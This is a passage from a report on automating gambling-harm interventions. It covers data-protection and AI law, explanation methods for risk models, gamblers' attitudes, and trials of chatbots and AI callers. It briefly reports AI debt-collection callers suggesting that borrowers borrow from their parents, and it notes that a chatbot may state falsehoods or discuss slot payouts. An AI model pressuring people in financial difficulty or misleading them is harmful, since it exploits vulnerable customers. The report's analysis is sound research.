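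The ICO judges whether a decision is significant by its effect on matters such as a person's finances, access to services, behaviour and choices. Its examples of significant decisions include automatically refusing credit and freezing a bank account because of suspected fraud. Recommending a television programme is usually not significant.

A block on gambling is likely to be significant because it cuts the customer off from a service and his account with it. If it also stops him from withdrawing his money, it resembles the frozen bank account. A deposit limit is less severe, but the Gambling Commission gives "disrupting customer choice" as an example of a significant effect, so operators should treat an imposed limit the same way. A very high limit that a customer never notices might not be significant.

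A prepared message with the customer's own figures is closer to the television recommendation, because the customer can read it, close it and carry on. But the ICO warns that a decision with little effect on most people can have a significant effect on someone at risk. Its examples of harmful influence include a children's game that profiles players and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. A bonus offer aimed at customers who a model predicts will be easy to tempt is much more like that game than a message about six deposits since midnight is.

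The ICO also advises companies to apply the safeguards to every decision of a given type unless they can reliably tell which people that type of decision significantly affects. A gambling operator usually can't, because it doesn't know which of its flagged customers are in trouble. The practical answer is to tell customers how to challenge a restriction whenever the system restricts their account.

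The law may apply even to the order of a call list. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes a hospital system that ranks patients by urgency without human involvement, and treats this as automated decision-making covered by the law. Waiting longer for a care call is usually far less serious than waiting longer for a doctor. But if an operator's staff call only the top 500 customers on a list, the operator has let the system decide that the rest get no call.

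### When a person's approval counts

Under the ICO's draft, a decision counts as human only if a person considers the relevant information, understands the system's limitations, and has the authority to change the result. These conditions apply to every decision, because spot checks leave some customers with no human involvement. Clicking a button, designing the system or entering the data is not enough. The company should record what the person did.

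This requirement is hard to meet for staff-approved contact. An employee who approves 300 proposed deposit limits in an hour has 12 seconds for each, barely enough to open the account, so the law would probably treat those limits as solely automated decisions. Approving 300 prepared messages just as hastily carries less legal risk, because an ordinary message is unlikely to count as a significant decision.

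A decision counts as human only if a person is involved before the company applies it to the customer. A review at 8 a.m. therefore doesn't turn a 3 a.m. block into a human decision, and the operator has to tell the customer about the block and his right to contest it without waiting for staff to arrive. Under the ICO's position, the customer keeps his legal right to challenge a block that was already in force when the review began. This weakens the argument, made by respondents to the Gambling Commission's consultation, that reviewing every case would remove that right because the process would no longer be fully automated.

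The ICO points out that people in financial difficulty or with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. A right to contest is little use to a distressed customer who has to find a form on the company's website at night. A button in the message announcing the block would be easier to use. Customers can also complain about the use of personal data under a statutory regime that began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026).

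### Health information and vulnerability

UK law remains strict about fully automating significant decisions that rely on special category data, which includes information about a person's health. A company may do so only if the customer has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A company that relies on contract or law instead of consent must also meet a test of substantial public interest.

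An operator may hold health data because a customer has told an employee that he has depression, or because it has recorded that he has a gambling disorder. Deposits and bets are not health data in themselves, but if a model infers a disorder from them, that inference could be. An operator might argue that Requirement 11 makes an automatic block "required or authorised by law", but the operator would still have to meet the public interest test. The Gambling Commission directs operators to a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 on safeguarding individuals at risk, which requires them to have a short policy document on how they handle such data.

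It is simpler to base automatic restrictions on recorded losses and deposits and to leave cases involving health information to staff. This also fits the Commission's view that many customers in vulnerable situations need support more than a restriction. The Commission warns that restrictions based only on personal or demographic factors could disadvantage some protected groups. A system should not, for example, block every customer who mentions an illness.

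The 2025 Act also limits how companies can use automation to protect vulnerable people. Every use of personal data needs a legal ground. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) explains that one new ground, recognised legitimate interests, covers safeguarding vulnerable individuals. A company that relies on it does not have to weigh its purpose against the person's own interests. However, Article 22B forbids companies to rely on it, even partly, for a significant decision that is solely automated. If a customer meets the legal definition of a vulnerable individual, an operator might use this ground to put him on a call list, but it would need a different one to block him automatically.

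### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies when the system distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gambling disorder is not on the list of vulnerabilities, although serious debt could be part of someone's economic situation.

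The analysis on Mondaq suggests the ban could cover a system that sends riskier offers to players in financial difficulty. A message that helps the same players set a limit would not exploit their vulnerability. The operator could use the same risk score to target both kinds of message, so it should control which departments can access the score.

The Act also requires that people who deal directly with an AI system be told so by the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Mondaq presents it as a duty of gambling operators, but the Act makes the provider of the system responsible for building in the notice. An operator that buys a chatbot should check that the notice appears, and one that develops its own must supply it. The duty is unlikely to apply to a prepared message that staff wrote and software only sends, because that is not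 a conversation with an AI system.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, documentation and controls on data. Gambling is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but according to Mondaq's analysis, some gambling tools could still qualify, including those that recognise emotions, assess creditworthiness or automate account restrictions. Emotion recognition and credit assessment are on the list, but it is less clear whether a tool that only automates account restrictions would qualify.

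The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reported that amendments known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit assessment. The delay does not affect the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities or the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system.

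### The Netherlands and Malta

Dutch law goes further than British law in requiring a conversation. Licensed online operators have a duty of care to prevent gambling addiction. If an operator has reason to suspect that a player is harming himself, it has to talk to him and advise him to join the national exclusion register. An automatic message can't replace that conversation. If he refuses to join, the operator has to notify the regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, which can register him against his will for at least six months.

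The Dutch regulator tightened its rules in 2024. Operators have to monitor play in real time and intervene promptly, which would be difficult if staff read alerts only in the morning. Since October 2024, players who want a monthly deposit limit above €350, or €150 if they are under 24, must first have contact with the operator, even if no model has flagged them. Operators also have to check whether a player can afford net deposits above €700 a month, or €300 for those under 24.

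Malta's gambling regulator, the Malta Gaming Authority, launched a voluntary AI Gaming Charter on 18 September 2026, as two lawyers reported in the Daily Maverick. Companies that follow it match their testing, documentation and human oversight to how each AI system could affect players. A system that blocks players would need more of all three than one that chooses between two prepared messages. The charter's principles also cover fairness, explainability and notification, and correspond to the AI Act and the GDPR. Because the charter is voluntary, an operator can't use it to justify something that either law forbids.

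### Banks, lenders and telephone calls

The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires British banks and lenders to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The regulator's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers expects firms to train staff to recognise and respond to vulnerability, make it easy for customers to disclose their needs, and check whether vulnerable customers fare worse than others. The regulator does not give firms a list of contacts they must automate.

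The rules allow a lender to send an automatic text to a customer who has missed a payment. If he replies that he has lost his job, the lender must be able to respond to that, and a system that only repeats the demand for payment would not meet this requirement. If the system refuses him a repayment plan without any human involvement, the refusal is likely to be a significant decision under the UK GDPR.

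In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use artificial voices. A company generally needs the customer's prior consent for such a call, and written consent if the call is marketing. The caller must identify itself, and a marketing call must include a way to refuse further calls. An employee who dials the number by hand and reads the same script aloud does not need consent under this rule.

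The rule matters most for debt collectors, who contact large numbers of people in financial difficulty. A debtor who gave a lender his number may have agreed to some calls about the loan, but the company should check what he agreed to before an AI voice calls him. The law is also less settled than it was in 2024, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts do not have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act. A court could therefore read "artificial" differently.

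### Duties for each action

| Action | Automation | What the company must tell the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a customer for staff, Great Britain | Required in practice for operators with many customers | How it uses personal data, in its general privacy information |
| Prepared message about the customer's own gambling | Allowed | Usually nothing beyond the same privacy information |
| Stopping marketing and new bonuses after strong signs of harm, Great Britain | The stop is required, and the regulator expects automation in some cases | Fair and clear terms about when it may withdraw a bonus |
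| Immediate limit or block after strong signs of harm, Great Britain | Automated action is required, and a limit or block is the regulator's main example | The decision, and his right to contest it and have a person review it |
| Significant automatic limit or block, EU | Restricted to contract necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent | The use of automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences |
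| Significant automatic decision based on health information, UK | Restricted to explicit consent, or to contract or law with a substantial public interest | The decision, and his right to contest it and have a person review it |
| Conversation with an AI system, EU | Allowed | That he is dealing with AI, by the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious |
| Call with an AI-generated voice, US | Restricted: prior consent is generally necessary | Who is calling and, for marketing, how to refuse further calls |
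| AI that exploits a listed vulnerability and is likely to cause significant harm, EU | Forbidden | A notice does not make it lawful |

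## Explanation and trust

A British operator that blocks a customer automatically has to tell him about the decision and his right to contest it. The right explanation depends on who will use it. A customer who makes his sixth deposit at 3 a.m. may want to know why the company picked his account and what he can change. The employee who calls him at 8 a.m. needs to know what to raise and how likely the flag is to be right. A regulator wants evidence that the system protects people, and developers need to find the customers it fails.

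Percy and colleagues argue that each of these groups needs its own kind of explanation, and that a company should first ask what the group wants to understand and why.

| Audience | Question | Useful explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Why me, and what can I change? | Facts from his own account, and whether a system or a person selected it | Whether he has a gambling problem |
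| Staff member | What should I raise, and how sure is the system? | The recorded behaviour, and how often similar flags were right | The customer's life outside the account |
| Regulator | Does it work? | Error rates for each group of customers, and the measured effect of contact | Why the system flagged one particular person |
| Developer | Where does it fail? | How the score changes with each feature, and which customers the model missed | Whether the labels were right |

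A regulator should ask for evidence that a system helps consumers before asking for explanations of its flags, because a company could explain every flag perfectly and still help nobody. Staff need those explanations more than regulators do. *Accuracy and Interpretability Trade-offs in Machine Learning Applied to Safer Gambling*, by Sarkar, Weyde and colleagues, reports the view of Dirk Hansen, then head of the British treatment charity GamCare, that an understandable model gives a counsellor specific behaviour to discuss. An employee on a care call has much the same need. The employee can start a conversation by saying "You have cancelled four withdrawals this month", but probably not by saying "our system rates you 82".

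The score is also a poor guide to the probability that a customer is in trouble. *Understanding the Risk Profile of Gambling Behaviour through Machine Learning Predictive Modelling*, by Dragicevic, Percy and colleagues, describes a Playtech model trained on equal numbers of customers who had self-excluded for at least six months and customers who had not. Suppose the model gives someone a 70 percent probability, and that this is accurate for such an evenly split group. At an operator where only 3 percent of customers are in trouble, the odds are (70 × 3) to (30 × 97), or 210 to 2,910, a probability of about 7 percent. An employee who saw "70 percent" on the screen would be badly misled. It is better to show how many of the past customers with that score turned out to be in trouble.

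### Global and local explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all customers, for example by ranking the features that influence it most. A local explanation describes why the model gave one customer a particular score. Developers and regulators mostly need global explanations, while staff and customers ask about a single account.

The gambling industry already wanted understandable models in 2016, long before it had good ones. At a responsible gambling conference that year, researchers asked the audience to choose between a model that was 90 percent accurate but impossible to understand and a fully understandable one that was 75 percent accurate. Seventy percent chose the understandable model and 20 percent the more accurate one. At a London meeting the same year, Paul Hope of the Gambling Commission also put understanding ahead of accuracy. But the conference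 question did not distinguish between failing to flag customers at risk and flagging customers who were not. Among 100,000 customers, the understandable model would also make 15,000 more mistakes than the other.

Sarkar and colleagues then tested whether an explainable model had to lose so much accuracy. Their random forest, trained on Ontario online casino data, would have filled about 3,000 pages if printed. They used an algorithm called TREPAN, which runs many cases through a complex model and builds a single decision tree that approximates its predictions. The smaller trees fitted on one page. The most accurate tree was 85 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for the forest.

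However, the trees that best imitated the forest matched its answer for only about 84 percent of customers. For roughly one customer in six, the readable tree would explain a decision that the forest had not made. An operator can avoid this by using the tree itself to flag customers. This loses some accuracy, but the explanation always matches the decision.

### How a feature risk curve works

Dragicevic and colleagues wanted to question a complex model directly, without building a simpler copy. Their method, the feature risk curve, shows how the model's predictions change when one feature changes and everything else stays the same. For the share of play at night, it works like this:

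1. Take the records of a large set of customers.
2. Give every customer the same very low share of night play, the 1st percentile in the data, and leave all their other features alone.
3. Run the altered records through the model and note the probability of self-exclusion it gives each customer.
4. Calculate the median of these probabilities, the range that contains the middle 20 percent of them, and the range that contains the middle half.
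5. Repeat with the 2nd percentile, the 3rd, and so on up to the 100th.
6. Plot the medians as a curve, with the two ranges as bands around it.

The bands help a reader judge whether a rise or fall matters. The researchers call the difference between two points weakly significant if the narrow bands do not overlap, and strongly significant if the wide bands do not overlap either. These rules of thumb don't replace a statistical test.

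Every point on the curve comes from the model itself, so the curve avoids the errors that an imitation of the model can introduce. But some of the altered records describe customers who could not exist. For example, step 2 can change the record of a man who gambled only between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. to show that he hardly ever plays at night, while keeping his long sessions and rapid deposits. The curve also doesn't show that night play causes harm, or that a customer would be safer if he moved the same gambling to the afternoon.

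### Why risk fell for night players

Dragicevic and colleagues applied the method to a model for a British bingo and slots site. They defined night play as the share of a customer's session time between midnight and 8 a.m. over 90 days. Predicted risk was highest for customers who did 38 to 68 percent of their playing at night. For those at 94 percent and above, it was about 3 percentage points below this peak, a weakly significant drop, and lower than for people who played by day.

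The researchers discussed the curve with five experts from the gambling sector, who found a harmless explanation. Someone who plays almost entirely at night may work shifts and have a steady habit, while someone who plays half the time at night may be starting in the evening and failing to stop. In later work by Percy and colleagues, however, experts challenged the fall in the curve and suspected that the self-exclusion label does not cover the most serious gamblers.

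Both accounts fit the curve, so plotting it better would not show which is right. An operator could ask a sample of low-scoring night players to complete the PGSI, or have staff call them. If they report as much harm as the customers at the peak, the label is flawed. Until someone checks, the shift-work explanation is only a plausible guess. Playtech advised operators to monitor the few customers who gamble most intensely, even if the model does not rate them as high-risk.

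In the original discussion, the experts did suspect the label when they considered a different feature, declined deposits. They had expected risk to climb steadily as a customer's bank refused more of his payments. Once about 18 percent of deposits had failed, however, predicted risk was only 1 to 1.5 points higher, which was not a significant difference, and it did not keep rising. The experts thought some very committed gamblers might never consider self-exclusion. The researchers added that bet size, time spent and other features already carried most of the same information. A flat curve therefore doesn't mean a behaviour is harmless, and staff should still take notice when a customer's bank refuses six payments in one night.

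### Explaining one customer's score

*Understanding Gambling Behaviors influencing the Risk Profile of a Player*, a presentation for Playtech (Sarkar, 2023), reports that gambling operators are more interested in local explanations than global ones. A common local method is feature attribution, which divides a customer's score among the customer's features. Many attribution tools, including the popular SHAP, use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's joint winnings among its members.

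Suppose a very simple model uses two features and gives these scores:

| | Few deposits | Many deposits |
|---|---|---|
| **Little night play** | 10 | 30 |
| **Much night play** | 20 | 70 |

A customer with many deposits and a lot of night play scores 70. A customer with neither scores 10, so there are 60 points to explain. If we add the deposits first, they contribute 20 points and night play contributes the other 40. If we add night play first, it contributes 10 points and the deposits contribute 50. The Shapley value of each factor is its average contribution over both orders, so the deposits get 35 points and night play gets 25.

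The same customer can also be compared with people who play mostly at night but deposit rarely. They score 20, which is 50 points lower than he does. This explanation attributes all 50 points to his deposits and none to night play, because the comparison group also plays mostly at night. Both calculations are correct, and neither the model nor the customer has changed. But an employee might ask him about playing at night after seeing the first explanation, and probably would not after seeing the second.

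*The Explanation Game* (2019) traces differences between Shapley-based methods to this choice of comparison, and reports that some of the resulting attributions are completely counter-intuitive. A statement that night play added 25 points is therefore incomplete without identifying whom the customer was compared with, but few staff screens have room for that detail and most customers would not want to read it.

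Other methods can contradict SHAP. LIME, another widely used tool, fits a simple equation that imitates the model for cases close to one customer. When Sarkar tried both, one feature lowered the predicted risk according to SHAP but raised it according to LIME. He concluded that companies need several methods, but when the methods disagree, staff still don't know which one describes the model. Dragicevic and colleagues criticise LIME for not measuring how well its equation matches the model, and cite research in which the equations were unrelated to the model's predictions.

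Conventional uses of SHAP and LIME also ignore the order of events, as Jagirdar, Talwadker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable and Interpretable Forecasts on Non-Smooth Multivariate Time Series for Responsible Gameplay*. A deposit one minute after a heavy loss may be an attempt to win the money back, while the same deposit before the loss is ordinary play. The researchers, who work for the Indian gaming company Games24x7, add that the main reasons for a score can shift over time, which they compare to treating a patient with a different drug every day. An employee who raised night play on Monday and deposit size on Thursday, although the customer had done nothing new, would have trouble convincing the customer that the company knew what it was worried about.

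A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, rather than giving attributions. A lender could tell an applicant, "We would have approved the loan if your salary had been £45,000 instead of £40,000." A gambling operator could tell a customer that the system would not have flagged him if he had made three deposits instead of six. The gambling example describes how to lower a score, which may not be the same as how to avoid harm, even though it sounds like useful advice. Under the night-play curve, a customer who does 60 percent of his playing at night could lower his predicted risk by doing nearly all of it at night. No responsible company would send him that explanation, even though it would be accurate.

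Even a correct local explanation can lead staff to the wrong conclusion about whether to make contact. Sarkar drew individual curves for three players the model had rated as risky. One did about 90 percent of his playing at night, which had no effect on his prediction, and the presentation suggests that he may be a normal player whom the company need not contact. But something else in his record had led the model to rate him as risky. Staff therefore have a reason not to mention night play when they talk to him, but its lack of effect on the prediction is a weak reason not to contact him at all.

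### Two messages for the same flag

When the man makes his sixth deposit at 3 a.m., the operator could send him a vague message:

> We have noticed a change in your gambling. Visit our safer gambling page for information and support.

It could also send a specific one:

> An automated check selected your account for this message. Since midnight you have made six deposits and lost £2,000. You can tap here to pause deposits until tomorrow, or ask a member of staff to look at your account.

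The vague message discloses almost nothing. If the customer's wife sees it on his phone, she learns that he gambles but not how much. It also gives him nothing to check or correct, and he may reasonably assume everyone gets it. He could take "a change" to mean the company suspects fraud or knows something about his health or bank account. The message claims so little that the company can easily defend it, but he can also easily ignore it.

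The specific message gives him two figures he can compare with his account history, tells him that no employee has judged him yet, and offers something he can do at once. *Experts caution against overreliance on AI in responsible gaming*, in Macau Daily Times, reports that Yardena Almagor of the supplier Mindway AI argued for the same approach at an industry panel. She said a system needs to explain what it has identified in a customer's behaviour, and that a label such as "high risk" is not enough.

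The specific message carries more risk if someone else reads it, so the operator should show it inside the account and keep the amounts out of any notification on a locked screen. The message may also reveal part of how the system works. A customer who concludes that six deposits trigger a message could make five larger ones instead. This is a reason not to publish the threshold, but a weak reason to hide customers' losses from them.

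The message also avoids the word "because". The model may have flagged him mainly for cancelled withdrawals last week, and given the problems with local explanations, the operator often can't say with confidence which behaviour led to the flag. He will probably still assume the deposits were the reason. If he asks, staff should be able to tell him that the check uses other information too, and what kinds. If a fixed rule sent the message after the sixth deposit, the operator knows the reason and should state it.

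Customers may distrust even a clear explanation if they suspect that the sender wants to make money from their gambling. The conflict between preventing harm and earning money from gambling was a central theme in the studies that Selin and Kauppila reviewed. At the Macau panel, Michael Auer of Neccton offered to help companies "earn more money with fewer problematic players".

### Do gamblers mind if AI judges them?

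The most direct evidence comes from a University of Calgary experiment that Raja, Kim and colleagues report in *Perceptions of AI-Based Interventions Among Online Gamblers*. They recruited 362 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States who had gambled online in the past year. Each participant read short scenarios in which an employee or an AI system had analysed a person's past bets. The scenario stated how certain the employee or system was that the person had a problem, from 0 to 100 percent, and named one of 20 measures, such as a self-test or a limit, that the company either requested or required. Participants rated on seven-point scales how effective the measure was, how right it was, and how much they would want it on the sites where they gambled.

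Certainty was the strongest predictor of all three ratings. Each extra percentage point apparently added about 0.02 points to a rating, so a rise from 25 to 90 percent certainty would add roughly 1.3. Limits had the highest average ratings, at 4.17 to 4.44, and permanent self-exclusion had the lowest, at 2.68 to 2.75. Ratings did not differ significantly by whether AI or an employee made the judgement, or by whether the measure was compulsory. People with more severe gambling problems rated the measures as more desirable and more effective, which is encouraging because they are the people a company most needs to reach.

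Raja and colleagues conclude that operators can be open about using highly accurate automated systems without losing legitimacy. That may be right when the system judges risk, but they did not test whether it matters who talks to the customer, since nobody in their scenarios telephoned him, answered his questions or listened to him. A gambler might accept software finding a pattern in his bets but still resent hearing about it from a machine. The results also come from a poster summary, which does not report how large a difference between AI and employee the experiment could have missed.

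The researchers took the effectiveness ratings as support for limits at about 25 percent certainty, but for self-exclusion and outreach only at about 90 percent. In the earlier example, 29 percent of flags were correct. If "outreach" includes telephone calls, participants would therefore accept a prompt to set a limit after such a flag, but not a call. That would be awkward for operators, because calls have the best evidence of changing what people do. Participants may have imagined a more accusing call than the ones Norsk Tipping makes. An employee who opens with the customer's recorded losses doesn't have to claim that the customer has a problem.

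In general surveys, people put more weight on human control. Percy and colleagues cite a 2019 poll for the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, in which people who doubted that the government would use AI ethically outnumbered those who were confident it would by 22 percentage points. The safeguards most likely to raise confidence were a human operator with the final say, a right of appeal to a human, and proven accuracy with easy-to-understand explanations.

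The two findings are compatible. Poll respondents considered government in the abstract, years before most people had used a chatbot, while the Calgary participants judged a particular measure on a gambling site. People can also accept an automated first judgement and want a person to make the final decision, and the Calgary scenarios ended before anyone appealed. An operator that lets a system select customers but lets staff reverse its decisions would satisfy both groups.

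In a study by Murch and colleagues, Canadian gamblers used information about error rates to judge tools that detect people in trouble. They gave more weight to finding those people than to avoiding false flags when rating how well a tool worked, but weighted the two about equally when rating whether it was ready for real use. A gap in error rates between age groups lowered their ratings of both how well a tool worked and how fair it was, even when its average error rates were the same. Operators could publish these figures, and customers would learn more from them than from a promise to use AI responsibly.

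### When staff trust the flag too little or too much

An employee can act on a flag that is wrong or ignore one that is right. After a few weeks of mostly false flags, she may understandably start skimming them and ignore a correct one. Better explanations won't prevent this if the flags are wrong too often to justify the time each one takes.

Staff can also approve whatever the system proposes. If they approve 99 percent of proposed deposit limits when only 29 percent of flags are correct, they are probably not checking much.

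Showing staff reasons next to the score may do little to reduce both mistakes. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a large experiment outside gambling that compared feature attributions with a "placebo explanation", which lets researchers separate the value of an explanation's content from the effect of simply seeing one. The attributions helped people only marginally, and in some cases led to worse decisions.

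A gambling company shouldn't assume the same result for its own staff, who know the subject and see the same kind of account every day, but it shouldn't assume a benefit either. A list of three reasons can make a mistaken flag look convincing, especially if the reasons match what the employee already believes about problem gamblers. The company can copy Dinu and colleagues' test by giving some staff real attributions, some a placebo and some only the account record, then comparing their decisions on past cases where the outcome is known.

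Staff also need a way to disagree. At the Macau panel, Wayne Gao, chief AI officer of the lottery technology company GENLOT, said that companies can't put AI in front of experienced casino staff and expect them to defer to it. He proposed showing staff the reasoning first, letting them overrule it, and learning from the cases where they did. This is sensible, but if staff believe that steady night players are harmless and overrule those flags, a model that learns from their decisions will flag even fewer of them, and nobody will find out whether the staff were right. Employees should record why they overruled a flag, and the operator should check some of those customers later, before using the decisions for training.

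### When a missing explanation should stop the contact

If nobody can say why the model gave a customer a high score, an automatic message can still report what is in the account record, but it should not give a reason for the flag.

Systems sometimes flag customers before they have done anything unusual that a message could cite. Jagirdar and colleagues' system forecasts excessive play about four weeks ahead on average, when a player may still be playing moderately. Until there is specific behavior to describe, the system can offer the customer general information about limits or monitor the account more closely.

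An operator should not automatically restrict an account if the only ground is a score it cannot explain. It could tell the customer that a model rated him as high-risk, but not what he had done, so he would have nothing to dispute. A member of staff should look at the account first. A block based on recorded losses and deposits does not have this problem, because the operator can explain it without interpreting the model.

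Automatic contact should also stop when the operator knows the reason for the contact but can't safely put it in a message. Suppose the customer's wife rang the company to say that he had spent the rent, and an employee noted it on his account. An honest explanation could expose her to his anger, and a message that gave his deposit pattern as the reason would be false. An employee can ask his wife what she is willing to have mentioned, decide what to raise, and talk to him about what the account itself shows.

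## Letting an AI system hold the conversation

Suppose the man who has made six deposits gets a prepared message at 3:01 a.m. and writes back, "I've just lost the rent." A system that only sends prepared messages can't respond to what he wrote. An AI system can ask when the rent is due, show him what he has lost this month, and offer to block his deposits until morning. But it can also tell him something false, fail to recognize that he is desperate, or discuss which slot machine pays best, and no employee will have approved its reply before he reads it.

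If a fifth of the 6,830 flagged customers in the earlier example replied, and the system wrote six messages to each of them, it would send about 8,200 messages that nobody had checked. At a rate of one serious error per 1,000 messages, it would make about eight serious errors.

A conversation also encourages customers to say things they would not say in reply to a notice about deposits, so a company that asks a customer at 3 a.m. how he is feeling has to be prepared to respond to what he says.

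### Motivational interviewing by a language model

Norsk Tipping's callers had trained in motivational interviewing, which relies on open questions and reflections. A simple reflection restates what the person has said, and a complex one adds a meaning the person has not stated. If a customer says, "I only play when the kids are asleep", a simple reflection would be "You wait until they've gone to bed", and a complex one "You don't want them to see it". The counsellor also points out the person's strengths, leaves the decision to them, and avoids confrontation and persuasion, which tend to make people defensive.

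Language models can produce such sentences. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 96 written practice conversations about alcohol or tobacco. They then tested the best three on transcripts of 34 real sessions between a psychiatrist and patients who wanted help with substance use. The model wrote its own reply at each point where the psychiatrist had spoken, and raters scored the replies with a standard coding manual.

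In the real sessions, 96 percent of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39 percent of the psychiatrist's. The models gave more than 2.8 reflections per question, while the psychiatrist gave 1.2. Under the manual, a ratio of 2 is good. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts, and the psychiatrist ranked first on 7. In a separate test, two other psychiatrists read the practice conversations and guessed whether a model or a person had written the therapist's lines. They were right 56 percent of the time, but would have been right 67 percent of the time if they had always guessed "model".

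The models scored well on technique, but the test did not include patients' reactions to their replies. The patients' words were fixed responses to what the psychiatrist had said, and the models never saw their own earlier replies. If a model's second reply would have upset a patient, it did not have to deal with that in its third. The psychiatrist's typical turn was also much shorter, at seven words compared with 27 to 46 for the models. A short question like "And then what happened?" scores low as a reflection but may keep a patient talking.

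An AI system with access to the account could also do the practical parts of a care call, such as showing the customer his losses and helping him set a limit. Ordinary software should retrieve the loss figure and apply the limit, because a language model can produce a wrong number as fluently as a right one. Jha and colleagues tested none of this, and it is a separate question whether customers gamble less after such a conversation.

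### The Gabi trial

Researchers in South Australia built a chatbot called Gabi for people who gamble and gave 31 of them access for 28 days. *Gabi*, Weragoda's final report on the project from February 2026, describes how therapists from a public gambling treatment service read the conversations each weekday morning. They followed up two participants who had expressed distress, and neither needed further help. Gabi referred two people to the treatment service. One completed a course of therapy, and the other declined to attend but kept talking to the chatbot.

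The trial recorded no critical incidents, but with only 31 participants, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 percent at 95 percent confidence. The researchers did not test whether Gabi reduced gambling. They plan a randomised trial with 66 people seeking therapy, comparing standard treatment with and without the chatbot.

Participants said Gabi was useful at night, when they had no one else to talk to, and one said, "It's AI. It's not gonna judge." Some asked it how to get the most from their bets before they talked openly about their gambling. One invented a game in which Gabi had to pick a number and a colour, then asked where to place the bet, but Gabi declined to help.

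An operator can learn from this study how therapists supervised the chatbot, but can learn much less about whether to start such conversations uninvited. The 31 people who enrolled had all chosen to talk to a chatbot about gambling, and the researchers had to show their adverts about 386,000 times to find roughly 125 interested people. Half of those who reported their spending gambled A$50 a week or less. A customer who is losing thousands may react quite differently to an uninvited message from the company that takes his bets.

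### AI callers in debt collection

The best direct comparison of AI and human callers comes from lending. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that telephones people who miss a payment. Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of the borrowers who were late for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan, about $42. Human callers handled half of them from the start. AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then human callers took over.

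The researchers measured the value of the money collected as a share of the overdue payment. The table shows how far the group called first by AI fell behind.

| Days after the due date | Who was calling the AI-first group | Shortfall against human callers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | 9 points |
| 5 | AI | 12 points |
| 10 | People | 2 points |
| 30 | People | 0.8 points |
| 360 | People | 0.7 points |

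Human callers recovered most of the shortfall within days, but a small part of it remained a year later. Borrowers whom AI had called first were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 payments. Borrowers first called at a weekend or by an inexperienced employee also repaid less initially, but that gap soon closed. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact by AI does damage that contact by a person doesn't, although they can't rule out that an equally ineffective person would do the same.

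The lender permanently assigned almost all debts of 300 yuan or less to AI callers. By comparing debts just below and just above that limit, the researchers estimated that AI callers collected 9 points less after a month and 5 points less after a year. The long-run gap was largest among borrowers with the worst credit scores. Borrowers with good scores may have needed only a reminder, which a machine can give.

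Borrowers did not hang up on the AI any faster than on people. But in the first call each borrower answered, conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter than those with a person, and borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay. Those who did promise the AI were 20 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a person.

This study used old technology. The calls date from 2021 to 2023, and the software sorted what the borrower said into seven categories, then answered from a script in a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic. A current language model can follow a much less predictable conversation, but better understanding would not help if borrowers felt less bound by a promise to a machine.

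The lender's calls also had a different goal from a care call, which is meant to leave the customer better off and usually costs the operator money. The lender's calls succeeded when the borrower paid, even with money borrowed from his parents, as the AI callers sometimes suggested. They also relied on a sense of obligation, whereas a gambler does not owe the operator any further bets or an explanation for stopping.

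Customers may feel less ashamed in front of a machine, which could make it more useful in a care conversation than in debt collection. Choi and colleagues cite research in which people minded less when a machine, rather than a person, saw them do something wrong. This makes it easier to break a promise to an AI caller, but it could also make it easier for a customer to admit that he has gambled away the rent. In Vixio's *Artificial Intelligence Set To Play Significant Role In Identifying Problem Gamblers* (2026), Francesco Rodano of Playtech similarly says that people may hesitate to talk to a human because they expect to be judged. Playtech would benefit from selling such a system, and nobody has compared what gamblers tell an AI with what they tell a trained caller.

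AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12 percent in an experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). A recruitment company randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. However, applicants want the interview to go well and expect to be asked questions, whereas a flagged customer has not asked for a conversation and may want it to end.

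Another option is staff-led contact, in which software chooses whom to contact and people do the talking, so no one has to trust a machine with the conversation. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in the Netherlands in which borrowers repaid more, with fewer calls, when an algorithm rather than collection officers chose whom to call.

### An AI system that persuades

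Newer models have performed much better in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted their views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours.

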